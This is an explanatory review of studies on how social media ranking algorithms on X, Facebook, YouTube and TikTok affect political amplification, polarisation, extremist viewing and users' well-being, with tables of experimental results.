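Amplification of 0% means the algorithm did not change a party's reach, and 100% means the party's reach doubled. In Canada, amplification was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. In the United Kingdom, it was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. The main party of the right was amplified more than the main party of the left in six of the seven countries. The exception was Germany, where the difference was not significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally got less amplification than moderate ones in the same country.

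However, when Huszár and colleagues measured politicians individually, they found no link between amplification and party. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two parties each have two politicians, each politician reaches 100 separate people, and the algorithm doubles each politician's reach by adding 100 readers. If one party's politicians both gain the same 100 readers, the party's total rises from 200 to 300. If the other party's politicians gain different readers, its total rises from 200 to 400. The right's advantage therefore came from how many different people its politicians reached together, and the study could not determine why.

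The study by Milli and colleagues, with data from February 2023, is closer in time to the X experiment. Tweets picked by the algorithm expressed 0.47 SD more anger than the newest tweets from accounts a user followed, and 0.24 SD more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies. Among political tweets alone, the gap in anger was 0.75 SD. Users liked the algorithm's political picks less than the newest political tweets, so their preferences do not fully explain the extra anger.

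The researchers also re-ranked the tweets shown to each person by how much that person said they wanted to see similar ones. Anger and hostility fell, but mainly because people had rejected tweets from their political opponents. Attacks on those opponents remained about as common. Ranking tweets by what users say they want may therefore make a feed both calmer and more one-sided.

Reading the algorithm's picks also made people feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 SD. Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarisation, but they asked about the parties in general at the end of seven weeks, while Milli and colleagues asked for a reaction to each tweet straight after people had read it. A feed can irritate people many times a day without permanently changing how they feel about the other party. Gauthier and colleagues do point to another experiment on X that shifted affective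 polarisation by moving hostile posts up or down the feed.

Conservative accounts may have gained visibility because of how they posted rather than their politics. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which also used feeds from February 2023, confirmed that the algorithm raised the visibility of right-leaning accounts more than that of left-leaning or neutral ones. Accounts gained more if they posted agitating content or if Musk replied to or retweeted them, and Musk's own posts did especially well. Accounts that posted more about politics tended to lose visibility.

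*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) found a different pattern in the feeds of automated accounts during the 2024 presidential campaign. For accounts set up to look left-leaning, X mostly amplified left-leaning users, and Musk was among those it showed less. It did the opposite for right-leaning accounts. The average boost was about 37% in left-leaning feeds and 30% in right-leaning ones.

Real people also argue with posts, which may pull their feeds in another direction. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study of 715 US users in September and October 2024. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their stated values, but posts the algorithm promoted tended to conflict with them. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people often replied to posts they disagreed with, and those replies seemed to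 strongly affect what the algorithm promoted. The pattern was stronger among Democrats. The study was observational, so it cannot prove that the replies caused the mismatch.

### What X has published about its code

Replies had a large weight in the older system. Twitter released much of its ranking code on 31 March 2023, a few months before the X experiment. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics explained that the formula counted a like as half a retweet, a reply as 27 retweets (or 54 likes), and a reply that the post's author responded to as 75 retweets. Negative signals had even larger weights. According to the newsletter helloai, a report counted as about −369, so a 1% chance that a user would report a post cancelled out roughly a 5% chance of a reply that its author answered.

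Fortune (2023) noted that Twitter's 2023 release did not define several machine learning models on which the ranking depended. The Knight First Amendment Institute also found that Twitter had revised the weights once soon after publishing them.

X has since replaced that system. PPC Land reported that the code X released on 20 January 2026 contains none of the features that engineers used to design by hand. *X For You Feed Algorithm*, the documentation from Musk's AI company xAI, describes a single model based on the company's Grok language model. It uses a person's past likes, replies and shares to predict how they will respond to each post, whether from someone they follow or a stranger. The final score is still a weighted sum of the predictions, but X did not publish the weights until 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that copying a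 post's link now counts 40 times as much as a like, and that the code includes bonuses for new authors and limits on repetitive content.

The August release made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. It added the filters that hide posts and a tool that shows frequent posters whether X has put labels on their account that affect its visibility. Outsiders can also run the ranking model.

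Researchers cannot tell from the code alone whether the feed favours one side. Gregor Wiedemann, in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, says that earlier versions openly revealed a preference for Musk's posts, and that the Grok-based code is less transparent than it seems. If the new model favours a party, it will have learned to do so from users' behaviour, so the preference will not be written in the code. Researchers could check for one by giving the model test posts, but they would also need to know that the live feed uses the same model. In July 2026 Musk promised to let third parties check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Gauthier and colleagues tested the older system, so it is unclear whether today's feed still moves opinion to the right.

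X has also changed how it treats replies. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, responded to the study of 715 users by confirming that angry replies had led people to see more of the posts that provoked them. He said that in July 2026 X multiplied the weight of a predicted reply by 15 when the post came from a friend, and that this cut such content by an order of magnitude. This is the company's account, and the study's data are too old to test it.

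## Experiments that re-ranked people's feeds

The Meta election studies needed Meta's cooperation, and the X experiment could only compare two feeds that X already offered. In 2024 two teams of academics tested their own rankings without the platforms' involvement, using a browser extension, a small program that people add to the web browser on their computer. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues moved hostile political posts up or down on X (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). Stray, Baker and colleagues tested five rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026). Both teams found small shifts in how people felt about the two parties.

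### What an extension can and cannot change

When someone opens X in a browser, X's server sends a batch of posts. The extension intercepts the batch and forwards the text to the researchers' server, which scores the posts and returns them in a new order. The browser then displays them as if X had chosen that order. This delays the feed by a second or more, which could itself annoy people, so both teams gave their control groups the same delay.

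The platform's recommender system still picks the original batch of posts. On X and Reddit, Stray and colleagues worked with up to 50 at a time. They left adverts and uncaptioned pictures in place because the software had no text to score.

The extensions did not work in mobile apps, where most social media use takes place. Like the Meta studies, the extension experiments left other users' feeds and creators' incentives as they were, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. In *Open Platform Field Experiments*, Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) suggest using open platforms such as Bluesky, where outsiders can supply the recommender system itself instead of editing its output. However, most people still use closed platforms.

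### Hostile posts on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), an earlier version of the Science paper, describes how a language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile, and these made up 10.6% of what participants normally saw.

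The 1,256 people who finished the study were US Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5% political. They joined in July and August 2024. After three days with their normal feed, some had hostile posts moved far down their feeds for the next week, while others had extra hostile posts added. Each group had its own control group. The researchers did not have access to all of X's posts, so they took the extra posts from other participants' feeds.

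Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (range 0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees cooler (range 0.2 to 4.8). Either result alone would be weak evidence, since both ranges almost reach zero. But feelings moved in opposite directions in the two experiments, as predicted, and short surveys inside the feed showed the same pattern. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few are likely to have adjusted their answers to please the researchers.

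Anger and sadness also changed by roughly four to five points out of 100, but only in the surveys shown inside the feed. Piccardi and colleagues could no longer detect a difference in emotions in the final survey, the day after the experiment ended. They did not test how long the change in warmth lasted.

An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain thought the result appeared to contradict the Meta election studies, but only Piccardi and colleagues singled out hostile posts. Their participants also saw more politics to begin with, partly because the researchers had deliberately recruited people with political feeds.

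Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that the team demoted posts rather than removing them because removal could raise concerns about censorship. Participants could still reach the demoted posts by scrolling far enough. It is less clear what a platform would lose by demoting such posts. The earlier version of the paper found no significant change in engagement, but The Decoder reports that in the published version, people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X.

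### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray and colleagues compared five ways of promoting constructive posts instead of only demoting bad ones. Two of the rankings used classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that also helped to fund this part of the experiment:

- *Uprank Bridging* moved posts and comments up if they scored well for qualities such as reasoning, compassion, curiosity and respect.
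- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also took off points for insults, threats, stereotyping, moral outrage and similar qualities.

The other three came from a competition judged by academics, and they changed which posts people saw:

- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties. A language model guessed how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat and an average Republican would find each post, on a scale of 1 to 5. A post needed at least 3 from both.
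- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that went against expectations, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician.
- *Add News* inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets of varied political leanings, matched to topics the user already saw. They made up at most 15% of the feed.

Diverse Approval borrows its principle from Community Notes, the system on X in which users add context to misleading posts. Community Notes favours notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other. The experiment used a language model's guesses instead of ratings from actual Democrats and Republicans, and the researchers did not systematically check those guesses.

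The final sample was 9,386 people, of whom a little over a quarter kept the platforms' own ranking. The study ran from September 2024 to February 2025, but only the two Jigsaw rankings started in early September. The others started in early October on X and Reddit and on 21 October on Facebook, so participants had used them for about three months when they answered the final survey in January.

The table shows each ranking's effect compared with the control group. An asterisk marks effects that are significant at the 5% level.

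| Ranking | Affective polarisation (SD) | Reported experiences (SD) | Facebook, minutes a day | X, minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 |
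| All five, as reported | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* |

The polarisation measure combines how warmly people feel towards each party with how comfortable they are having friends from each. On warmth alone, the gap between the parties shrank by 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (the confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.0 to a rise of 0.1). About half of the overall reduction in polarisation seems to have come from people feeling less warm towards their own party. That counts as a reduction under the researchers' definition, but it is not what most people would hope for.

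Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Well-being, empathy for the other side and support for political violence did not measurably change. Neither did knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds contained extra news. For the measure of experiences, participants reported whether they had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. This measure worsened mainly under Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, both of which put posts from unfamiliar accounts in people's feeds.

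Stray and colleagues conclude that better rankings need not conflict with a platform's business, because the effects on use were small and sometimes positive. But the loss of 22 seconds a day on Facebook was nearly 7% of the time participants spent there on their computers, which averaged only about five and a half minutes a day. LinkedIn's engineers presented a 2.1% gain in time spent as a success for their new ranking system, so Facebook would be unlikely to ignore a loss three times as large.

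The reported gain in time on X is also doubtful as a summary of all five rankings. The time figures in the bottom row nearly match those the paper gives for the two Jigsaw rankings combined. A simple average of the five separate estimates for X is about +0.13 minutes, less than half the reported figure. The separate rows are a better guide, and in them time on X rose under some rankings and fell under Diverse Approval.

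### Could an effect this small matter?

A fall of 0.027 SD would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 49th percentile, a change nobody would notice in a friend. Across a large population it could still matter, particularly at the extremes. Among 100 million people on a bell-shaped distribution, about 2.3 million are more than 2 SD above the average. If everyone moved down by 0.027 SD, about 140,000 fewer people would be above that level. This assumes that the most hostile people move as much as everyone else, which the experiment did not establish.

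Stray and colleagues note that affective polarisation in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year, so 1.5 degrees equals two and a half years of the increase. They acknowledge that other interventions reduce polarisation more, by 5.4 degrees on average, but most are one-off exercises that are hard to repeat for millions of people. A platform could change its ranking for everyone and leave the change in place. The researchers also expect a larger effect if the new ranking applied on phones and creators started writing for it.

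The comparison with the yearly rise needs some care. The researchers think the study ran long enough to capture the full effect. If so, the reduction would happen only once, and polarisation could then go on rising from a slightly lower level.

Participants spent little time on the feeds that were altered. Before the rankings changed, the median participant with data for Facebook spent 2.6 minutes a day on it in the browser, and the median for X was about 13 seconds, compared with 19 minutes a day on X in the study by Piccardi and colleagues. This light use supports the researchers' case in that the ranking may have a much larger effect on people who see it for an hour. It also weakens their case, because so little exposure makes any effect less likely and chance a more plausible explanation for a borderline result.

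The polarisation result could plausibly be due to chance. If the rankings had no effect on polarisation, a difference at least this large would turn up about 2% of the time. The researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance, and a strict correction for ten tests would require that probability to be below 0.5%. The worsening of people's experiences meets this threshold, but the polarisation result does not. The correction may be too strict, since four of the five rankings had the stated aim of reducing polarisation. All five estimates also point in the same direction, but they share a control group, so an unusual control group would skew them all in the same direction.

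Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 answered the final survey. The researchers had planned for up to 12,000. Departures in the first two weeks cannot have biased the comparison, because the extension did not change anyone's ranking during that time. Later departures could have if, for example, Add News drove away people who were tired of politics. But participants in every group answered the later surveys at similar rates, and a check based on their background and initial polarisation found no sign of this. The dropout is a bigger problem for applying the result to other people, since those willing to keep a research extension on their computer for months may be unusual.

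The experiment and the study by Piccardi and colleagues together make it likely that ranking can shift how people feel about the other party by a degree or two. There is no evidence so far that this changes anything else, such as support for political violence.

### Telling a feed what to show

In these experiments the researchers chose the ranking, but platforms have also begun to let users say what they want. Facebook introduced "Show more" and "Show less" buttons in 2022 and later renamed them "Interested" and "Not interested", according to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022). Clicking "Not interested" shows only that someone disliked a post, so the software has to infer whether the problem was the subject, the tone or the author.

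The written requests that Facebook now accepts can be more specific. Users type them into a chatbot prompt (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*), and they apply to short videos as well as the main feed (MediaPost, 2026, *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization*). Instagram's "Your Algorithm" instead shows users the topics that the system has inferred and lets them edit the list. In an explanation carried by Civic Tech Field Guide, Instagram says that its recommender system used to represent interests only as numbers, but that language models can now examine a cluster of similar posts and give it a name, such as "men's fashion".

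Bluesky gives users more control over their feeds. Slashdot's *Bluesky's Newest Product* describes Attie, an assistant that builds a custom feed from a written description, with no coding. A writer at Techdirt used an AI tool to make a personal news digest that drew on his Bluesky account and factored in that he had spent the day hiking.

There is little public evidence on how many people use such controls. Princeton University's *What happens when social media users take back control?* describes a test in which 15 people used Bonsai, a research tool for building Bluesky feeds, for an average of 12 days. Most enjoyed shaping their own feed, but they found that building one from scratch took considerable effort. People who volunteer for such a test are probably keener to adjust their feeds than the average Facebook user, who may never open the settings.

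People who do use the controls may not ask for a less divided feed. Written requests also make it easier to filter out political opponents, whose tweets people tended to reject in the study by Milli and colleagues.

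## YouTube recommendations and the filter bubble

The idea that personalisation hides opposing views predates these experiments. Eli Pariser, an American activist, named it in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. According to *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021), he argued that recommendation software guesses what each person would like to see, so people encounter fewer views that conflict with their own.

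People often confuse the filter bubble claim with two others. The echo chamber claim is that people choose like-minded company with or without an algorithm. The rabbit hole claim is that recommendations lead people step by step to more extreme material. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made this case against YouTube in the *New York Times* in 2018, writing that even videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons.

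Suppose someone watches a video opposing gun control. In a filter bubble, YouTube then suggests more videos from that side than the person would otherwise have come across. In an echo chamber, the person seeks out and subscribes to such channels. In a rabbit hole, the suggestions move on to conspiracy theories about school shootings. Researchers cannot tell which of these happened from viewing history alone. They also need to know what YouTube suggested and what the person would have watched without the suggestions.

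### Who watches extremist channels

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, used a browser extension to record the videos that 1,181 US adults watched and the recommendations beside them. Participants installed it between July and December 2020, and the typical person kept it for 133 days. The researchers used lists compiled by academics, journalists and campaign groups to identify 290 extremist channels, such as that of former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke. They also identified 322 "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. Joe Rogan's channel accounted for over a fifth of participants' viewing time on these alternative channels.

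Only 6% of participants watched any extremist video and 15% watched any alternative one, while 44% watched a mainstream news channel. About seven people, or 0.6% of participants, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. People who already subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of the views of extremist videos. Non-subscribers who watched any extremist video spent an average of about two seconds a week on them.

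These viewers tended to hold related views already. Most participants had answered questions about sexism and race in 2018, and hostility towards women in those answers predicted what they watched two years later. The researchers' model predicts 0.4 minutes a week of alternative videos for someone with the lowest hostility score and 383 minutes for someone with the highest. About half the views of alternative and extremist videos came straight after a visit to another website, but so did 42% of views of mainstream news videos.

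To look for rabbit holes, Chen and colleagues counted how many people met a series of increasingly strict conditions:

| Condition, added to those above | Participants | Share of all video visits |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 7.3% | 0.17% |
| Moved to a more extreme type of channel by doing so | 5.4% | 0.07% |
| Did not subscribe to that channel | 4.7% | 0.02% |
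| Did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 3.0% | 0.01% |

Only 1.0% of participants met all four conditions and ended up at an extremist channel. The definition is strict because it excludes subscribers, some of whom may have found their channels through earlier recommendations. It is also lenient, because it would count a single click from a cookery video to Joe Rogan, whereas Tufekci described a long descent. If the 3% held for YouTube's roughly 250 million US users, 7.5 million people would have had at least one such click, though most may have left after a few seconds.

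The same data look more like a filter bubble for the small audience already watching alternative or extremist videos. Of the recommendations shown beside extremist videos, 41% led to other extremist videos, and of those shown beside alternative videos, 48% led to other alternative videos. Recommendations to either kind were very rare beside mainstream news and other videos. The data cannot show whether these viewers would have watched as much of this material without recommendations.

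### Accounts that copy real viewers

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the user's influence on what they watch from the algorithm's. They took the viewing histories of 125 real people from a panel that tracked desktop browsing in 2021 and 2022. Most of these people watched far-right channels. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, which gave YouTube the same evidence about all four. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed simple rules instead. One took the top recommendation beside the video, one took a random recommendation from the same sidebar, and one took a random recommendation from the homepage.

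On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the accounts that copied people. The difference was small for centrists and large for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. An extra test with viewers of far-left channels gave similar results.

In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to copying a moderate viewer. After about 30 videos, their sidebar recommendations looked like those of any moderate user. The homepage changed more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90. Someone who loses interest in extreme material can therefore get away from most of it fairly quickly if they watch something else.

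Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that YouTube's recommendations, if anything, moderate what people watch. Their experiment shows that viewers watched more partisan videos than they would have by accepting whatever YouTube put first or by choosing at random from its recommendations. But they did not compare YouTube with a version that had no recommendations. The viewers had seen recommendations too, and may have picked out the most partisan ones. A recommender system could offer mostly moderate videos and still supply partisan ones to viewers who want them.

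Other audits sound more alarming partly because an account can receive many partisan recommendations and still receive fewer than a committed partisan would choose. Haroon and colleagues audited YouTube with 100,000 automated accounts and concluded that it steers right-wing users to extreme content, as described in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Haroon and colleagues also found that videos became more extreme as an account followed more recommendations, as the rabbit hole claim predicts, but only slightly.

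Audits also disagree about which political side YouTube favours. Brown and colleagues asked real users to log in to their own accounts and click through more than 20 recommendations by a fixed rule. The recommendations matched users' politics only modestly and leaned centre-right for everyone. Another team found a left-leaning skew in 2023, as it reports in *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*.

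### Slanted recommendations and opinions

Liu and colleagues measured whether recommendations changed people's minds, which none of these studies did. They built a copy of YouTube's interface and controlled what it recommended. In three experiments, participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more, each from a list of four recommendations. For a random half of participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched. For the rest, two took each side. People who already had a clear position started with a video from their own side.

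The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than they did with balanced recommendations, and conservatives chose liberal videos 12 points less often. Most differences in opinion were indistinguishable from zero. The researchers scored views on each policy from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. In the third experiment, slanted recommendations moved conservatives to the right by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video to the right by 0.05. An earlier experiment on the same topic, with participants from a different source, found neither effect.

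A fourth experiment, with 1,032 people, tested the rabbit hole directly. Some watched a fixed series of minimum-wage videos that became steadily more extreme, and others watched a series that stayed at the same level. The increasing extremity made no detectable difference, although the side the videos took did shift moderates' views. Liu and colleagues also found no trend towards more extreme videos in the recommendations they collected from YouTube, where extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones.

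The four experiments recruited 8,883 people, but their result is less decisive than such a large sample makes it sound. Participants made at most four choices each, so a shift of 6 to 12 percentage points amounts to between a quarter and a half of one video. Sessions averaged 23 minutes for up to five videos, so committed liberals and conservatives with slanted recommendations probably watched only a minute or two more from their own side. Liu and colleagues defend the session length by noting that the typical persuasion experiment they reviewed lasted 101 seconds and that such experiments often find effects. But those experiments usually compare people who saw a message with people who didn't, whereas here both groups saw much the same mix.

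The experiments also suggest that the echo chamber effect is weak, at least for these two topics. Liberals and conservatives chose videos from their own side only 4 to 5 percentage points more often than if they had picked at random. Some may have misjudged which side a video was on, since participants in a separate test often could not tell this from its picture and title.

### Long exposure, small groups and the 2019 changes

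A single session is weak evidence about years of use, and Liu and colleagues surveyed people immediately after they watched, so even the small shifts they found might have faded by the next day. Longer studies have other limitations. Chen and colleagues followed people for months but did not change their recommendations. Haroon and colleagues nudged more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users towards balanced news. The users watched more of it, but this had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Cutting like-minded sources on Facebook for three months had no detectable effect on attitudes either.

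A few people could react strongly to recommendations without changing the average much. Suppose slanted recommendations moved one person in 100 by 0.5 on Liu and colleagues' scale, half the distance between the most liberal and most conservative answers. The average would move by 0.005, a quarter of the smallest shift that the experiments could reliably detect. Recruiting more people would help, but Liu and colleagues had already struggled to find enough people for such a long study. For ethical reasons, they also avoided the topics that worry critics most, such as white nationalism.

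Chen et al. and Hosseinmardi et al. are better placed to study rare viewers because they deliberately recruited or selected them. But both relied on desktop browsing, so they missed what people watch on their phones. Hosseinmardi et al. also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and YouTube may respond differently to someone who watches at a normal pace.

Evidence is hardest to obtain for the period before 2019, the year YouTube changed its system to recommend less "borderline" material. The company first reported a 50% fall in watch time from recommendations of such material, and later a 70% fall for recommendations from channels people did not subscribe to. Chen and colleagues note that nobody outside the company had checked these figures against data on what people watched. All three main studies began after the change, so they cannot refute what Tufekci wrote in 2018. Liu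 and colleagues partly address this limitation by creating recommendations more slanted than YouTube's own.

Earlier recommendations may also have created the audience that Chen and colleagues found. Someone could have discovered an extremist channel through YouTube's recommendations in 2017, subscribed, and appeared in the 2020 data as a person who sought it out. Similarly, people in the experiment on X kept following accounts they had discovered through the algorithm. The 2018 survey answers don't settle whether participants' views came before the recommendations, because participants could already have been using YouTube for years.

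Comment histories offer some evidence about the earlier period. Ribeiro and colleagues examined 330,000 videos and found that people who commented on milder fringe channels often went on to comment on "alt-right" ones, the most extreme group in the study. YouTube recommended alt-right channels beside the milder fringe videos, but the researchers found no such recommendations beside mainstream news. The findings fit a path from fringe to extreme channels better than one that starts with ordinary viewing, but they don't show how much of the movement was due to recommendations and how much to the commenters' own changing tastes.

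### Political videos on TikTok

On YouTube people usually click on the next video, but on TikTok the feed chooses it. Because this gives TikTok's recommender system more control, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) audited it during the 2024 US presidential campaign, in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. Each week for 27 weeks, they set up 21 new accounts on separate phones, with locations in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts spent a day watching up to 400 videos from either Democratic or Republican channels, then six days watching whatever the "For You" feed played. The 323 accounts with usable data received more than 280,000 recommendations.

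Both kinds of partisan account received more content from their own side than neutral accounts did, as Pariser would have predicted. But the Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than the Democratic accounts did from theirs, while the Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the opposing side. Most of the difference in opposing content came from videos attacking the account's own party. In the researchers' breakdown, anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of what Democratic accounts were shown, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of what Republican accounts were shown. Videos supporting the other party were about equally rare for both. The Democratic accounts were therefore hardly sealed off from opposing views, but most of the opposing content they received was hostile.

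Popularity does not obviously explain the skew. The researchers simulated 48 feeds that chose videos using public counts such as likes, shares and followers, and none produced as large a Republican lean. Watch time might explain it, but outsiders cannot see how long people watch each video. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, estimates that to explain the skew, Republican videos would need an advantage on some hidden measure 9.4 times as large as their combined advantage in likes, comments, plays and shares. The researchers consider that unlikely but cannot test it.

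The starting videos may also have affected the results. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to elected officials, while the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators. If TikTok groups viewers by the type of creator they watch, the two sets of accounts would have got different feeds for reasons unrelated to party. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore do not claim that TikTok's algorithm is biased, and say they cannot determine the cause.

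Their audit also could not measure whether anyone's views changed, because it used automated accounts. A Democrat who sees an attack on Kamala Harris might believe it, argue with it in the comments or swipe past it. The audit would record the same exposure in each case, although the person's reaction would affect both their opinion and the videos they see next. The researchers also surveyed 1,008 TikTok users, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report seeing more content from their own side than a year earlier. That matches the audit, but Trump won the election during that year, which would probably have produced more pro-Trump videos under any ranking.

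More recent work suggests that results depend heavily on how the accounts behave. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), automated accounts watched many partisan election videos, but this alone did not noticeably personalise their political recommendations. Ibrahim and colleagues' accounts had also only watched videos, yet their feeds changed at once. TikTok may have changed its system between the two studies, or the accounts may have differed in some way that affected its recommendations. Repeating the 2024 audit would not settle the question now that the campaign is over. Even at the time, its researchers could not follow the skew past 11 November, when TikTok stepped up its detection of automated accounts.

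## Instagram, young users and the 2026 settlement

Facebook and Instagram started with posts from friends but have since moved a long way towards the design of TikTok, which was built around videos from strangers. The best-known figures on this shift come from a competition case. In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US regulator, sued Meta for holding an illegal monopoly, and in November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for the company. The FTC had argued that Facebook and Instagram competed only with Snapchat and a small app called MeWe, according to his *Memorandum Opinion*. The judge disagreed, partly because people no longer use Meta's apps mainly to keep up with friends. Americans spend 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram viewing content from friends, according to an AFP report on the ruling carried by SpaceDaily.

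Meta had a reason to want these figures to be low, since they helped to show that it competes with TikTok and YouTube. The figures also measure shares of time, and watching a video takes longer than glancing at a friend's photo, so friends probably supply a larger share of posts than of viewing time. Friends also still share things with each other. Tech Policy Press' *Key Excerpts Meta Wins Bout With FTC Over Instagram WhatsApp Deals* quotes Boasberg as writing that people now tend to scroll through recommended content and send what they like as a private message.

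The court found that the apps had continuously improved, rejecting the FTC's further argument that they had got worse, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms*. That finding concerns competition law and does not settle whether the apps are good for their heaviest users, many of whom are teenagers.

### Features that keep people scrolling

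A feed of friends' posts runs out. If someone has 200 friends who each post every four days, there are about 50 new posts a day. Recommended videos from strangers never run out, which makes several other design features more powerful:

- Endless scrolling loads more posts before the user reaches the bottom, so there is no natural place to stop.
- Autoplay starts the next video unless the user does something to prevent it.
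- Notifications bring back people who have left the app.
- Like counts put a public number on how others responded to a post, which invites comparison.
- Personalised ranking fills the feed with whatever the user is most likely to respond to.

Lawsuits over teenagers' mental health have focused on these features because a federal law, Section 230, partly protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In April 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that this protection does not automatically cover claims about how a company designs its own product, according to *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026).

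Plaintiffs call the result addiction. Neither of the main diagnostic manuals lists social media addiction as a disorder, but there is good evidence that many people use these apps more than they want to. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave a random group of American adults a tool for limiting their own time on apps such as Facebook and Instagram. The tool cut their use of those apps by 16%, even though they were already free to use them less. The researchers estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

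Compulsive use may also be a better warning sign than time spent. *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors* (Xiao et al., 2025) followed about 4,300 American children from around age ten. Those who increasingly struggled to cut down on social media, or felt distressed without it, had roughly twice the risk of suicidal behaviour. Total screen time at the start of the study did not predict that risk. But distressed children may turn to their phones for relief, so the study cannot show that compulsive use came first.

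### What happens when people leave

Experiments in which people deactivate their accounts give the clearest evidence of social media's effects. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of American adults to stay off Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent with friends and family. They felt slightly better, knew less about the news, and were still using Facebook about a fifth less several weeks after the experiment.

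A much larger experiment, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, was part of the 2020 election project with Meta. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for mood. Some users deactivated their accounts for six weeks and the rest for one, so the results show the effect of five extra weeks away.

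In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) studied the opposite change, the arrival of Facebook. It reached American colleges at different times from 2004 onwards, so they could compare students' mental health before and after it arrived with that of students at colleges that did not yet have it.

| Change | Who | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks without Facebook, 2018 | Adults | Well-being up 0.09 SD |
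| Six weeks without Facebook instead of one, 2020 | Adults | Emotional state up 0.060 SD |
| Six weeks without Instagram instead of one, 2020 | Adults | Emotional state up 0.041 SD |
| Facebook's arrival at a college, 2004 onwards | Students | Poor mental health up 0.085 SD |

These effects are small on average. In an exploratory analysis of the 2020 experiment, women under 25 accounted for most of the benefit of leaving Instagram. As with polarisation, a small change can still matter across a whole population. If 10% of people are above some threshold for depression, a shift of 0.06 SD for everyone would raise that to about 11%.

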